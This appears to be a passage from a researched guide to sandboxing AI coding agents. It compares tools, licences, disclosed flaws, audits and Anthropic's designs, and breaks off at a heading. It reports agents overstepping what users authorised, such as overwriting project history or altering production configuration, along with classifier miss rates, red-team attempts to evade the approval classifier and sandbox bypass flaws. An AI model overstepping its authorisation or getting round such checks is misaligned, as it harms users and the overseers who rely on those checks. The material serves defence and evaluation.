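Companies also have reason to check the result because Claude Code combines the lists of writable folders from every settings file, so a user or a project can add to the folders an administrator allows. Anthropic warns against adding folders that contain programs or startup scripts, because other software with wider permissions may later run whatever the agent has written there.

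### MicroVMs on a laptop

Docker Sandboxes runs each whole agent in its own microVM on the user's computer, which confines the agent's file tools as well as its commands. Docker shares only the project folder with the microVM, so no rule is needed to block the agent from reading login keys stored elsewhere on the computer.

In Docker's microVM, the agent can install software, change system settings and start its own containers, which Claude Code's built-in sandbox can't support. Docker also turns off the agent's permission prompts by default because it considers them unnecessary inside the microVM.

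An agent in Docker's sandbox can change or delete anything in the project folder, although Docker tells users that their host "stays untouched". That folder usually contains the project's version history too, so users need a backup somewhere else.

microsandbox is also a local microVM tool, but it is better suited to developers who are building their own agents. One command starts a microVM from a standard container image, without an account or administrator rights. Developers can also control it from programs in Rust, TypeScript, Python, Go or Ruby. microsandbox names Athena Intelligence, which runs the software on physical servers at AWS, among its users. Developers who work with private data should restrict its open network default first.

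Both products give the agent a Linux machine, even on a Mac. Prasakis points out that SideKernel, which does the same, is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications. Developers of those applications may be better off with a sandbox based on Seatbelt, because it runs commands on macOS itself.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Windows users had fewer options until Microsoft released Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which also runs on Linux and macOS. An early preview came out in June 2026, and version 1.0 followed on 7 October, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026).

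With MXC, a developer lists the files and network destinations that a piece of code needs, and a "backend" suited to the computer enforces the list. In the preview, the default backends were a restricted process on Windows, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Despite the word "containers" in its name, MXC therefore normally relies on the host's kernel, as the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code do.

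Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The policy lets the agent edit the website's code and read the production server's configuration, but not change that configuration. Even if the agent decides that changing it is the quickest way to finish the job, MXC is supposed to block the change, because the agent has no control over the policy.

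For longer jobs, MXC can run an agent in a separate Windows session under its own user account. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that an agent in that session can't use the person's desktop, clipboard or keyboard input. The separate account also lets administrators distinguish the agent's actions from the person's in the logs. MXC's microVM backends were still experimental in version 1.0.

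It is harder to judge how far to trust MXC. During the preview, Microsoft warned users not to treat any MXC configuration as a security boundary, because some generated policies were known to permit too much. On Windows, the preview also couldn't block particular folders or filter traffic by destination. Version 1.0 arrived about four months after the first preview. CodeReport Global notes that general availability is not a security certification and that support still varies between backends. It recommends testing each policy on the exact system where it will run, and warns against using MXC's audit mode, which turns off protection, with untrusted code.

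Many people may use MXC without choosing it, because GitHub (2026) built the local sandbox for its Copilot coding agent on MXC and included it in the standard subscription. Companies can set and enforce the sandbox's rules centrally through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing employees' devices. At launch, the Copilot sandbox covered only shell commands, so it had much the same gap as Claude Code's.

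| Tool | Kernel | Files that code can reach at first | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's sandbox | Host's | Can read almost everything, write in the working folder | macOS, Linux, Windows |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Host's | Can read almost everything, write in the working folder | macOS, Linux, and Linux inside Windows (WSL2) |
| Docker Sandboxes | Its own | The project folder | macOS, Windows, Ubuntu |
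| microsandbox | Its own | Folders the user attaches | macOS, Linux, Windows |
| MXC | Host's by default | Files the developer lists | Windows 11, macOS, Linux |

### Why many people don't use one

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 38.2% were running a sandbox and seven had given up on sandboxes.

The 33 people with sandbox experience mostly complained about inconvenience. Eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and eight had trouble with network connections, including connections between the sandbox and their own computer. Seven found it hard or slow to share files. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

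Prasakis concludes that sandboxes need to be easier to use. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort, which fits that conclusion. The 35 people who had never used a sandbox gave different reasons. They could choose more than one, and 21 said they had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult.

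People who have never thought of looking for a sandbox won't benefit from an easier one, so a sandbox that is already on when they install the agent would probably help them more. Seven of the 35 said that the sandbox built into their agent was sufficient, so they may have been using one without counting it. If all seven were, the share of users with a sandbox would rise from 38.2% to 48.5%.

The small, informal sample isn't the survey's only weakness. Prasakis also wrote the answer options, which may have steered people towards certain complaints.

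### What the 23 tests measured

Prasakis then compared SideKernel with other microVM sandboxes that run on a Mac and let people use coding agents in a terminal. The comparison used 23 tests based on the three most common complaints. A tool passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task.

In one test, Prasakis shared a 10 GB file with the sandbox and checked that it arrived intact. Other tests checked whether an image from the Mac's clipboard could be pasted into Claude Code, whether installed packages survived a restart, and whether the user could block internet access to all but chosen sites.

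| Tool | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A sixth tool, VibeBox, met the criteria, but Prasakis couldn't get it to work on either of two Macs.

Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel tied for first place, but their features differ greatly. Docker Sandboxes could limit the network to an allowlist of chosen sites, show which sites the agent had contacted and store any password or key outside the sandbox. SideKernel could do none of these, although it keeps Claude's own login outside. It could paste text and images between the Mac and the sandbox and reuse the Mac's existing Claude login, which no other tool could. Each test counts equally, but for anyone with confidential files, an allowlist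 is clearly worth more than the ability to paste images.

A more basic problem with the comparison, which Prasakis acknowledges, is that the same person designed the tests, ran them and built one of the products. Fixing the pass criteria in advance limits this bias but can't remove it, because the choice of tests also affects the result. Without the three tests that only SideKernel passed, Docker would have 19 out of 20 and SideKernel 16.

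At least one judgement went against SideKernel, though. To pass one test, a sandbox had to let users bring in an outside file without typing a command on the host. Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and SmolVM all needed such a command, but Prasakis passed them anyway. Applying the test strictly would have cost each of them a point, leaving SideKernel in first place.

microsandbox's score of 12 says little about its quality for other uses. Prasakis describes it as designed mainly for agents that other programs control, and most of the tests concern a person working in a terminal. None of the 23 tests tried to break out of a sandbox, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. The scores can help a Mac user choose a convenient tool, but not a secure one.

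### Software for an organisation's servers

A company that runs agents for hundreds of employees needs to create, assign and delete sandboxes automatically. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project from the Kubernetes community, adds this ability to a cluster, a group of servers that Kubernetes manages together.

An administrator first writes a template, which specifies the sandbox's software, isolation technique and resource limits. A pre-warmed pool holds sandboxes that are already running from that template. When an agent needs one, its harness submits a claim, a request that names the template. The project's controller, a program that watches for such requests, can then assign a sandbox from the pool. Each sandbox has a stable identity, so the harness can find it again later in the task.

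Agent Sandbox manages sandboxes but leaves the isolation to other software. In Podala Narasimha's sample definition, the line `runtimeClassName: gvisor` selects gVisor. An administrator can choose Kata Containers there instead. Without that line, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default, which is usually an ordinary container, so the sandbox could have no more isolation than any other container.

Other lines in the sample stop the code from running as an administrator and from changing the system's files. Each sandbox gets at most one processor and 1 GiB of memory. The sample also withholds the token that Kubernetes normally gives programs for sending commands to the cluster, because generated code doesn't need it.

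The sandbox definition doesn't cover the network. Podala Narasimha recommends blocking all traffic in both directions and giving most sandboxes no access to outside services. If an agent needs to reach its model provider, the administrator should allow the provider's domain name. Kubernetes' standard network rules work with IP addresses, which change, so the cluster needs an additional tool such as Cilium to allow traffic by name. Agents that manage the cluster need further rules. In one example, Kubernetes rejects an agent's attempts to delete a running application or reduce it to zero copies, even if the agent has stolen a valid token.

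Podala Narasimha's design has seven layers of technical controls, one of which is the sandbox. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design stops attacks or how much it slows agents down, so the only support for the design is the paper's reasoning and what is known about the individual parts.

OpenSandbox is another open-source option. Prasakis's comparison lists it as running code in containers by default, with microVMs as an option. The containers share a kernel, so the default is a weak choice for running code from customers who don't trust each other. OpenSandbox is controlled by programs and doesn't offer the kind of terminal a person would use with Claude Code. On a Mac, it needs a separate Linux virtual machine.

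### Is it worth running one's own?

Running a sandbox on your own machine is usually worthwhile for one person with a laptop. The built-in sandboxes and Docker Sandboxes take little work to maintain, and the computer is already paid for. The decision is harder for an organisation, which has to do all the work a hosted service would otherwise do.

The main attraction of running a sandbox in-house is that files stay on machines the organisation controls. That matters for medical records or unreleased source code, and it may be the deciding factor if a contract forbids sending the data to another company. But to get the full benefit, the organisation also has to run the model itself instead of sending prompts and files to a provider.

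Self-hosting also avoids the per-second fee, but upkeep and servers can cost more than the fee would. At the E2B rates given earlier, a machine with two processors and 4 GB of memory costs 16.6 cents an hour. If upkeep takes an engineer ten hours a month at $100 an hour, that $1,000 would instead rent about 6,000 hours of the hosted machine, leaving aside E2B's monthly subscription. That is enough to run eight machines day and night, and a company that hosts its own still has to pay for servers. A company that uses far more than this could save money by self-hosting, particularly if it already has spare servers and people who know Kubernetes.

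That upkeep includes patching the host's kernel, the isolation software and the system image that each sandbox starts from. Podala Narasimha's sample uses one exact version of the image, so nobody can quietly replace it, but security fixes arrive only when an administrator selects a newer version. Even then, sandboxes already waiting in the pool keep the old version until they are replaced.

The organisation also has to predict how many sandboxes it will need. When a definition sets only upper limits, as the sample does, Kubernetes normally reserves the full amount for each sandbox. A pool of 20 idle sandboxes would hold 20 processors and 20 GiB of memory.

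Monitoring takes more than collecting the sandbox's own logs. Podala Narasimha recommends linking each user's request to the model calls, tool calls and approvals that followed, so that an investigator can work out why an agent did something. Someone also has to read the alerts whenever the agents are running, even at night.

A small team without this expertise is probably safer with a hosted service, as long as it sets the network rules itself and is allowed to send its data there. An organisation with steady demand, confidential data and an experienced Kubernetes team has a good reason to run its own sandboxes. It should start with one group of employees and measure the hours of upkeep before moving everyone over, since those hours could easily cost more than the machines.

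## What do open code, audits and past flaws tell a buyer?

A broken sandbox can run commands and create files normally, with no sign of a fault until some code tries to get out. Anyone choosing a sandbox to rent or install therefore has to rely heavily on indirect evidence, such as its source code, documentation, audit reports and past flaws.

### Which parts are open?

Companies often call a product open source when they have published only part of it. A sandbox product can have three parts. The isolation layer confines the code. The client library lets a customer's program request sandboxes and send commands to them. The control system assigns each sandbox to a server, decides who may reach the sandbox and calculates what the customer owes.

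The isolation layer matters most for security, but a mistake in the control system can also give one customer access to another's sandbox. Companies tend to publish the client library because developers have to install it anyway, but it does little to protect anyone.

In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed point. Apache-2.0 is a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the code, even as part of a closed-source product.

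| Product | Isolation layer | Client library | Control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Apache-2.0 | Apache-2.0 | Apache-2.0 |
| microsandbox | Apache-2.0 | Apache-2.0 | – |
| Anthropic's sandbox-runtime | Apache-2.0 | No separate library | None; it runs on the user's machine |
| Daytona | Closed since June 2026 | Public | Closed since June 2026 |
| Modal | Closed, but uses gVisor, which is open | Apache-2.0 (JavaScript version) | Closed |
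| Docker Sandboxes | Proprietary | Proprietary | – |

E2B has published the most code, including the software that manages its servers. At the other end, the package catalogue Ecosyste.ms lists the licence of Docker Sandboxes as "Proprietary — Docker Inc.", and Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor, so buyers can't read the program that keeps an agent inside its microVM.

Modal's JavaScript library is open, and anyone can read gVisor's code, but buyers can't see how Modal configures gVisor or what it has built around it. Anthropic's runtime is completely open, but it does fairly little itself because the operating system enforces the restrictions. On a Mac, it relies on Seatbelt, whose code Apple hasn't published.

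### Why companies publish their code, and why they stop

E2B mainly argues that a customer's security team can read the code that isolates its agents. The slogan in E2B's *Built in the open* is "Audit the code, not a whitepaper". Customers can also run the whole system themselves without a contract, so they can leave E2B's cloud without rewriting their agents.

Free code also attracts users. E2B counts about 14 million downloads of its libraries in 30 days, although automated systems that reinstall the same library probably account for many of them. Some users report bugs or submit fixes, which saves the company work.

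E2B earns money by running its software for customers who don't want to run it themselves, either in its own cloud or in the customers' cloud accounts. This business works partly because hosting E2B yourself is difficult. Helix's *Self-Hosted E2B Alternatives* (2026) calls it "a real project" because it involves running two further systems that coordinate the servers. However, Helix sells a competing product, and E2B also offers a version for a single machine, which should be easier to host.

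The commercial risk is that, under Apache-2.0, a rival such as a large cloud company could host E2B's code and charge less, without having paid to develop it. People who use the free version also ask for help and expect old versions to keep working. And a company has less control over dropping a feature or charging for it when anyone can copy the last free version.

### Daytona's move to private code

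Daytona (2026) released version 0.179.0 of its platform in May under AGPL-3.0, a stricter licence than Apache-2.0. Anyone, including a rival, can host the software as an online service, but they must give that service's users the source code for any changes they make.

On 11 June 2026 Daytona announced that it was closing its production code, and gave security as the only reason (Daytona, 2026). AI can now search a public repository for flaws faster than any human team, and Daytona argued that publishing its isolation layer showed attackers how the boundary its customers pay for is built. It noted that in January an AI system had found all twelve previously unknown flaws fixed in one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some of those flaws were more than 25 years old.

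The old repository is still public, and Daytona's users can keep running and changing that code, but they no longer get updates. Helix describes them as owning "a fork with no upstream", a copy with no original project to supply repairs. A sandbox needs repairs whenever someone finds a new way out of it, so these users have to maintain the code themselves, switch products or send their work to Daytona's cloud.

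pepicrft (2026), in *Closing for security*, doesn't believe the official explanation. The essay argues that sandboxes have become so similar that providers struggle to stand out, and that investors want a company's code to look like a valuable asset. On this view, security is a respectable reason for a commercial decision. pepicrft compares Daytona with the scheduling company Cal.com, which also cited security when it closed its code. The commercial pressure is plausible, but the essay has no direct evidence of why Daytona's managers acted. They could easily have had both motives.

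#### Does closing the code make Daytona safer?

Daytona is right about what AI can do. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes an automated workflow that found unreported flaws and significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, all of which had been through years of automated testing and security review. An attacker could use a similar workflow to look for flaws in a sandbox.

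Closing the code shuts out friendly researchers as well as attackers. Vidoc Security used AI tools to find a critical flaw in Daytona that let users reach other people's sandboxes. A proxy stored the fact that a key was valid, but not which sandbox it was valid for. The flaw was in access control, so even a perfect microVM wouldn't have prevented it. Daytona says it will keep running AI tools on its own systems. Closing the code therefore improves security only if it hinders attackers more than losing outside help hurts Daytona.

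People can sometimes study closed code too. Rivet's *We Reverse-Engineered Docker Sandbox's Undocumented MicroVM API* (2026) describes how outsiders worked out an interface that Docker hadn't documented and built their own tool on it, though they didn't break the isolation. They could study the software because Docker installs it on users' computers. Daytona's code runs on Daytona's servers, so it should be harder to study. An attacker can still read the last public version, which probably resembles the current one, but that version will become less useful as Daytona rewrites its code.

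Daytona's cloud customers may therefore gain a little protection over time, but they can no longer check the isolation layer for themselves, and self-hosting users no longer receive fixes.

#### microsandbox's open runtime

microsandbox has the same kind of boundary to protect and has made the opposite choice. According to microsandbox's *open-source microVM sandboxes for AI agents*, the runtime that customers can install for free is the same one that runs in its paid cloud. The company charges for the machines and for what large customers need around them, including single sign-on, audit logs, quotas and invoices. It is also inviting companies to try a version that runs in their own cloud accounts.

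This arrangement gives microsandbox a reason to keep the runtime open, since people who try it on a laptop can move to the cloud by changing a setting. But it doesn't guarantee that the runtime will stay open. Daytona was proud of its public code too, and Helix concludes that a vendor's licence is "a decision, not a constant". A buyer who depends on microsandbox or E2B should keep a copy of the source and know who would maintain it. Helix also notes that microsandbox describes its software as experimental and warns of changes that could break customers' programs.

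### An empty list that allowed everything

A flaw in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime is a good test of how much open code helps. Anthropic released the runtime as a research preview in October 2025, and Claude Code uses it to restrict commands. If a user supplied an empty list of allowed domains to prevent all network access, the runtime didn't block any network traffic.

Miggo's *CVE-2025-66479* explains the mistake. The program used a single yes-or-no value to decide both whether it needed a proxy and whether to restrict the network. When the list of allowed domains was empty, the proxy had nothing to check, so the value was "no" and the program ran without a proxy or a network restriction. A user who allowed no domains could therefore reach the whole internet, although allowing one domain would have restricted them to it.

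Anthropic separated the two decisions. Any network setting, including an empty list, now turns on the restriction. With the restriction on, code on Linux starts with no network connection of its own. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits Ben Drucker with reporting the flaw and lists 0.0.16 as the first fixed version. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the Claude Code fix to 26 November, 37 days after the sandbox's launch.

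Open code helped people find the flaw. Drucker raised it on the project's public page, and three days later another researcher, Aonan Guan, reported it independently after reading the source. Anyone can also read the fix and confirm that it addresses the cause. But the code had been public for about a month when Drucker raised the flaw, so publication didn't prevent it or expose it immediately. A user could have found it without the source code by setting an empty list and trying to open a web page. That test takes a minute and is worth running on any sandbox a buyer is considering, open or closed.

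#### What users learned about it

Anthropic requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for the library but not for Claude Code. Guan objected that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library, so a team with the faulty setting had no way to know that its sandbox had effectively been off.

The flaw's low severity scores also made it easy to ignore. GitLab gives it 2.3 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 1.8 under a newer version of the scoring system. GitLab's score assumes that an attacker needs high privileges on the machine and that little confidential data is at risk. Neither assumption suits a sandbox, which exists to hold untrusted code near important files. If the attacker needs no privileges and the data loss could be serious, the same formula gives 6.2, or medium severity. Buyers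 should therefore check what failed before they look at the score.

A second, less publicized flaw in the same network filter also let code reach sites that the user hadn't allowed, and it had been there since the sandbox's launch. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team found the flaw, published the fix in the runtime's repository on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw three days later and complained that it had no CVE and no mention in the release notes. The OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026) lists no confirmed attack that used these flaws.

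To its credit, Anthropic repaired the flaw before Guan reported it, but its silence about the flaw created a different risk. PentesterLab (2026) warns that a small, clean repair can show attackers exactly what the flaw is, and that AI models can keep reading code changes indefinitely. For four days, anyone following the repository could have spotted the weakness while Claude Code users waited for the new version. PentesterLab doesn't conclude that projects should hide their repairs. With a public advisory, users can at least learn as much as attackers already know and have a reason to update.

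### Why many advisories can be a good sign

It is tempting to compare products by counting their advisories, the public notices that describe a flaw and its repair. The count depends on more than the quality of the software:

advisories = flaws × share that someone finds × share that the company publishes

A sandbox with fewer published advisories can have more remaining flaws. Suppose one sandbox has 20 flaws. Researchers find 10, and the company fixes and publishes them all. Another sandbox has 100 flaws, but hardly anyone examines it. Researchers find four, and the company fixes all four but publishes only two. The first sandbox then has 10 advisories and 10 remaining flaws, while the second has two advisories and 96 remaining flaws.

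In July 2026 the advisory list for Anthropic's runtime still had only one entry, GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, although Anthropic had fixed a second flaw in March. A buyer who judged the runtime by that list would have thought it had a better security record than it did.

The details of advisories are more useful to a buyer than the number of them. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) describes an error in Claude Code's check for read-only commands that could let a command write files on the host. It credits Adam Chester of the security firm SpecterOps, so at least one outside specialist has examined the product closely. Buyers can also look at how quickly the company fixed each flaw and whether it warned the people affected.

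A long list of past flaws can still be a bad sign. If the same kind of mistake keeps recurring, the design or the testing probably needs work. One network filter failed twice in its first six months, which is a reason to test it carefully even though both flaws are now fixed.

A company can publish advisories without publishing its code. Daytona's *Updates* includes a notice about exposed credentials in sandboxes and a post-mortem of an incident in 2025. Both came out before Daytona closed its code, so the next few years will show whether it keeps publishing such reports. With the code closed, customers will find it harder to notice if it stops.

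### Documentation, audits and penetration tests

Most buyers will never read a sandbox's source code, so they depend on the company's description of the sandbox. Simon Willison, the developer who reported the Cowork problem, complained in May 2026 that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes as an exception, partly because it included risks the company had missed.

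A buyer can learn from good documentation which boundary exists, what it is supposed to stop and which gaps the company already knows about. The documentation also gives the buyer specific claims to test, but it can't establish that the software matches them, as the empty list showed.

Even basic facts can be hard to find. Daytona promised to keep explaining how its isolation works, but in August Helix listed Daytona's method as "not public since closing". Prasakis lists both a shared kernel and a microVM for Daytona. A customer with confidential data should get written confirmation of which one will run its code.

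A SOC 2 report covers the company more than the sandbox. An independent accounting firm examines controls such as who can log in to the servers, how staff approve changes and how the company handles incidents. A Type I report assesses the design of those controls on one date, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Modal's *Best Code Execution Sandboxes for AI Agents in 2026* says Modal has completed a Type II audit. Modal also signs agreements with Enterprise customers that must follow HIPAA, the US law on health data.

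Such an audit can find problems that don't show up in the source code, such as a former employee who can still log in to the servers. But the auditor doesn't normally try to break out of a sandbox. The company also decides which systems the report covers, and the report may list controls that failed. A badge on a website doesn't show any of this, so buyers should ask for the report, which companies usually share under a confidentiality agreement. They should check its dates, the systems covered and the exceptions.

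In a penetration test, the company pays outside specialists to attack the product, so the result is much closer to what a sandbox buyer wants to know. The result depends on what they attacked. A week spent on the login page doesn't test the isolation layer. In the most useful test of a hosted sandbox, the specialists would run hostile code as one customer and try to reach the host, the provider's internal network and another customer's files. They can cover more in the same time if they have the source code, so a company with closed code can still give its testers some of the benefits of open code by sharing the source with them.

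If the testers find nothing, the buyer learns only that those testers didn't break in during the time they had. The result also goes out of date quickly. Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime* lists 45 versions of Anthropic's runtime in about six months, or one every four days. When software changes this fast, a yearly test mostly covers versions that users should already have replaced.

### Proof of what is running

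Published source code also doesn't show which version a provider runs when it hosts the sandbox. A customer who reads all of E2B's repository still won't know whether E2B's servers run that version, an older one or one with private changes.

Cryptographic attestation can close part of this gap. When a virtual machine starts, the hypervisor or the processor calculates a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if any part of the software does. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the software can't reach. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. For example, in the confidential mode of AWS Nitro Sandboxes, AWS can withhold decryption keys until it receives a signed fingerprint.

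A match shows that the expected software started, but not that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has taken control of it since. The customer also needs to connect the fingerprint to readable source code, usually by building the software from that source and getting an identical result. Otherwise, the customer has proof that the provider is running a particular program but can't tell what it does.

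Some attestations cover much less. Modal (2026) released version 1.7.0 of its Python library with a signed record of where the files came from, which PyPI verified on 1 December. This protects customers from an impostor's copy of the library, but PyPI warns that it doesn't audit packages. The record also doesn't cover the servers where Modal runs the agent's code, because the library runs on the customer's side.

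Few buyers of hosted sandboxes can fully verify what the provider is running. A customer who builds E2B or microsandbox from source and runs it in-house knows which version is in use, but still needs someone who can read the code.

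## Why does Anthropic use a different sandbox for each product?

Anthropic sells Claude to people who chat, people who program and people who do office work, and it built a different sandbox for each group. The choice of sandbox depends mainly on where the code runs and whether the user can tell a safe command from a dangerous one. Anthropic explained the designs, and several risks it had missed, in an engineering article in May 2026.

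### Three products and their boundaries

Claude runs code for claude.ai users in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. The container mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers, so the user doesn't have to judge any commands.

Most of the security work before launch was therefore conventional, such as configuring networks and making internal services check each other's identity. gVisor had already faced skilled attackers for years, so Anthropic's reviewers concentrated on the newer parts built around it. With this design, Claude can't open the user's project folder or keep a workspace for the next session.

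Claude Code needs the developer's own files and tools, so it runs on the developer's computer. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because developers can read shell commands, know that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it, and already install strangers' packages several times a week. Anthropic later added the Seatbelt and bubblewrap sandbox. When it is on, developers mostly judge requests to go beyond it.

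Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. Someone who has never used a terminal can't tell whether the command is harmless, so asking for approval would add little protection.

Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that didn't depend on the user's answers. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, using Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. Anthropic says the only parts of the host visible inside were the user's chosen folder and Claude's configuration folder. Passwords and keys stayed in the host's password store. Cowork can also share a folder as read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them, though Claude could presumably still overwrite their contents.

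| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system rules on the developer's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Mainly protects | Anthropic and its other customers | The developer's computer and data | The user's files outside the chosen folder |
| What Claude can still reach | The session's files and connected services | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, approved sites | The chosen folder, allowed sites and connected services |
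| What the user must judge | Which services to connect | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Which folder and services to connect |

A developer's expertise makes the weaker boundary in Claude Code more defensible, but only if developers use that expertise when a prompt appears.

### How closely do people read permission prompts?

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to the May article. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented. Users evidently do refuse some requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

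Many users had also weakened the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Anthropic then paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

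The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own files. But the decline during a session is consistent with people getting tired of reading prompts. The decline also makes the 84% cut in prompts from Claude Code's sandbox more valuable, because a session that would have had 100 prompts has about 16, and the user sees fewer of them while tired. Even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, though, so fewer prompts can't solve the problem alone.

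Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt Claude more often while it works. It expects this kind of supervision to become less reliable as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

### Replacing the person with a model

Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model, called a classifier, to approve or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude can read files and edit the project without this check. For a shell command or a web request, the classifier first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reconsiders with more careful reasoning.

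The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the files and pages Claude has read, so neither those explanations nor instructions hidden in a web page can lead it to a bad decision. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. The quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But the complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. The 17% is based on about nine misses, so given sampling error alone, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

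In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. Adding reviewers this inattentive to auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also commissioned tests from outside companies. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier, and Anthropic responded with changes that reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode.

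*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code's checker missed 16 of 24 actions (67%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. Another comparison in the paper has a baseline of 10 misses in 24 (42%), so the exact rate is uncertain. Both rates are much higher than the rate in Anthropic's study with paid testers, probably because a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than an ordinary one that the user didn't ask for.

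Anthropic's own analysis of the misses found that the classifier usually recognised the danger but read too much into a vague request. It might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for example, as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the outside test, adding an explicit statement of what the user had authorised cut misses from 67% to 8%, and wrongly blocked actions from 42% to 2%. A stronger model didn't help in the same way. It refused to give any verdict in the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so the model caught more bad actions only by blocking many good ones too.

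Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's evidence supports choosing auto mode over approval prompts that people barely read. But the May article describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one, and users still have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves. Many people may therefore be using auto mode without the sandbox that is supposed to contain its mistakes.

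### Moving Cowork's agent loop to the host

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine with the code. Claude Code's harness can let a command run without the sandbox, but no program outside Cowork's virtual machine could do that. If the virtual machine failed to start, however, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault.

Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* states that Claude can now keep using its file and web tools when the virtual machine fails, while shell commands wait for it to recover.

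Anthropic also moved local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the host. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it could break them. Some had to run on the host anyway because they used a database or another program there.

Anthropic argues that moving the loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach. The argument is sound for that code, since any harmful script Claude writes runs in the virtual machine in either version. Separating the loop from the code may even improve security, as it did in Managed Agents.

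The argument doesn't cover the tools that now run on the host. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists file reads and writes, web requests and local MCP servers among them. Anthropic's permission checks, rather than the hypervisor, now have to keep the file tools inside the folders the user has connected.

Suppose a hidden instruction leads Claude to request a login key from another folder. The first design was meant to keep the key out of the virtual machine, so a mistake in the file tool alone couldn't expose it. After the move, the tool and the key are on the same machine, so a mistake in the permission check could expose the key. Such checks are easy to get wrong. For example, Anthropic warns that a shortcut inside an allowed folder can point to a file outside it, so the program has to find the file's real location before checking the path.

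The change matters most for local MCP servers, which Anthropic now treats like any other software a user chooses to install. Administrators can turn them off, but someone using Cowork without an administrator has to decide which ones to trust. Anthropic didn't expect these users to judge whether a shell command was safe, and judging a whole program is no easier. The change made Cowork consistent with Claude Desktop, which already ran local MCP servers this way, but that isn't evidence that running them this way is safe.

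The loss of security therefore looks small for people who use only Cowork's built-in tools, if Anthropic's checks work, and considerably larger for people who add local servers without a review. Anthropic's article gives no test results that would settle this. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* points out that Claude also works outside the virtual machine, on the user's actual desktop, when it controls the screen and mouse.

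#### Cowork moves to the cloud

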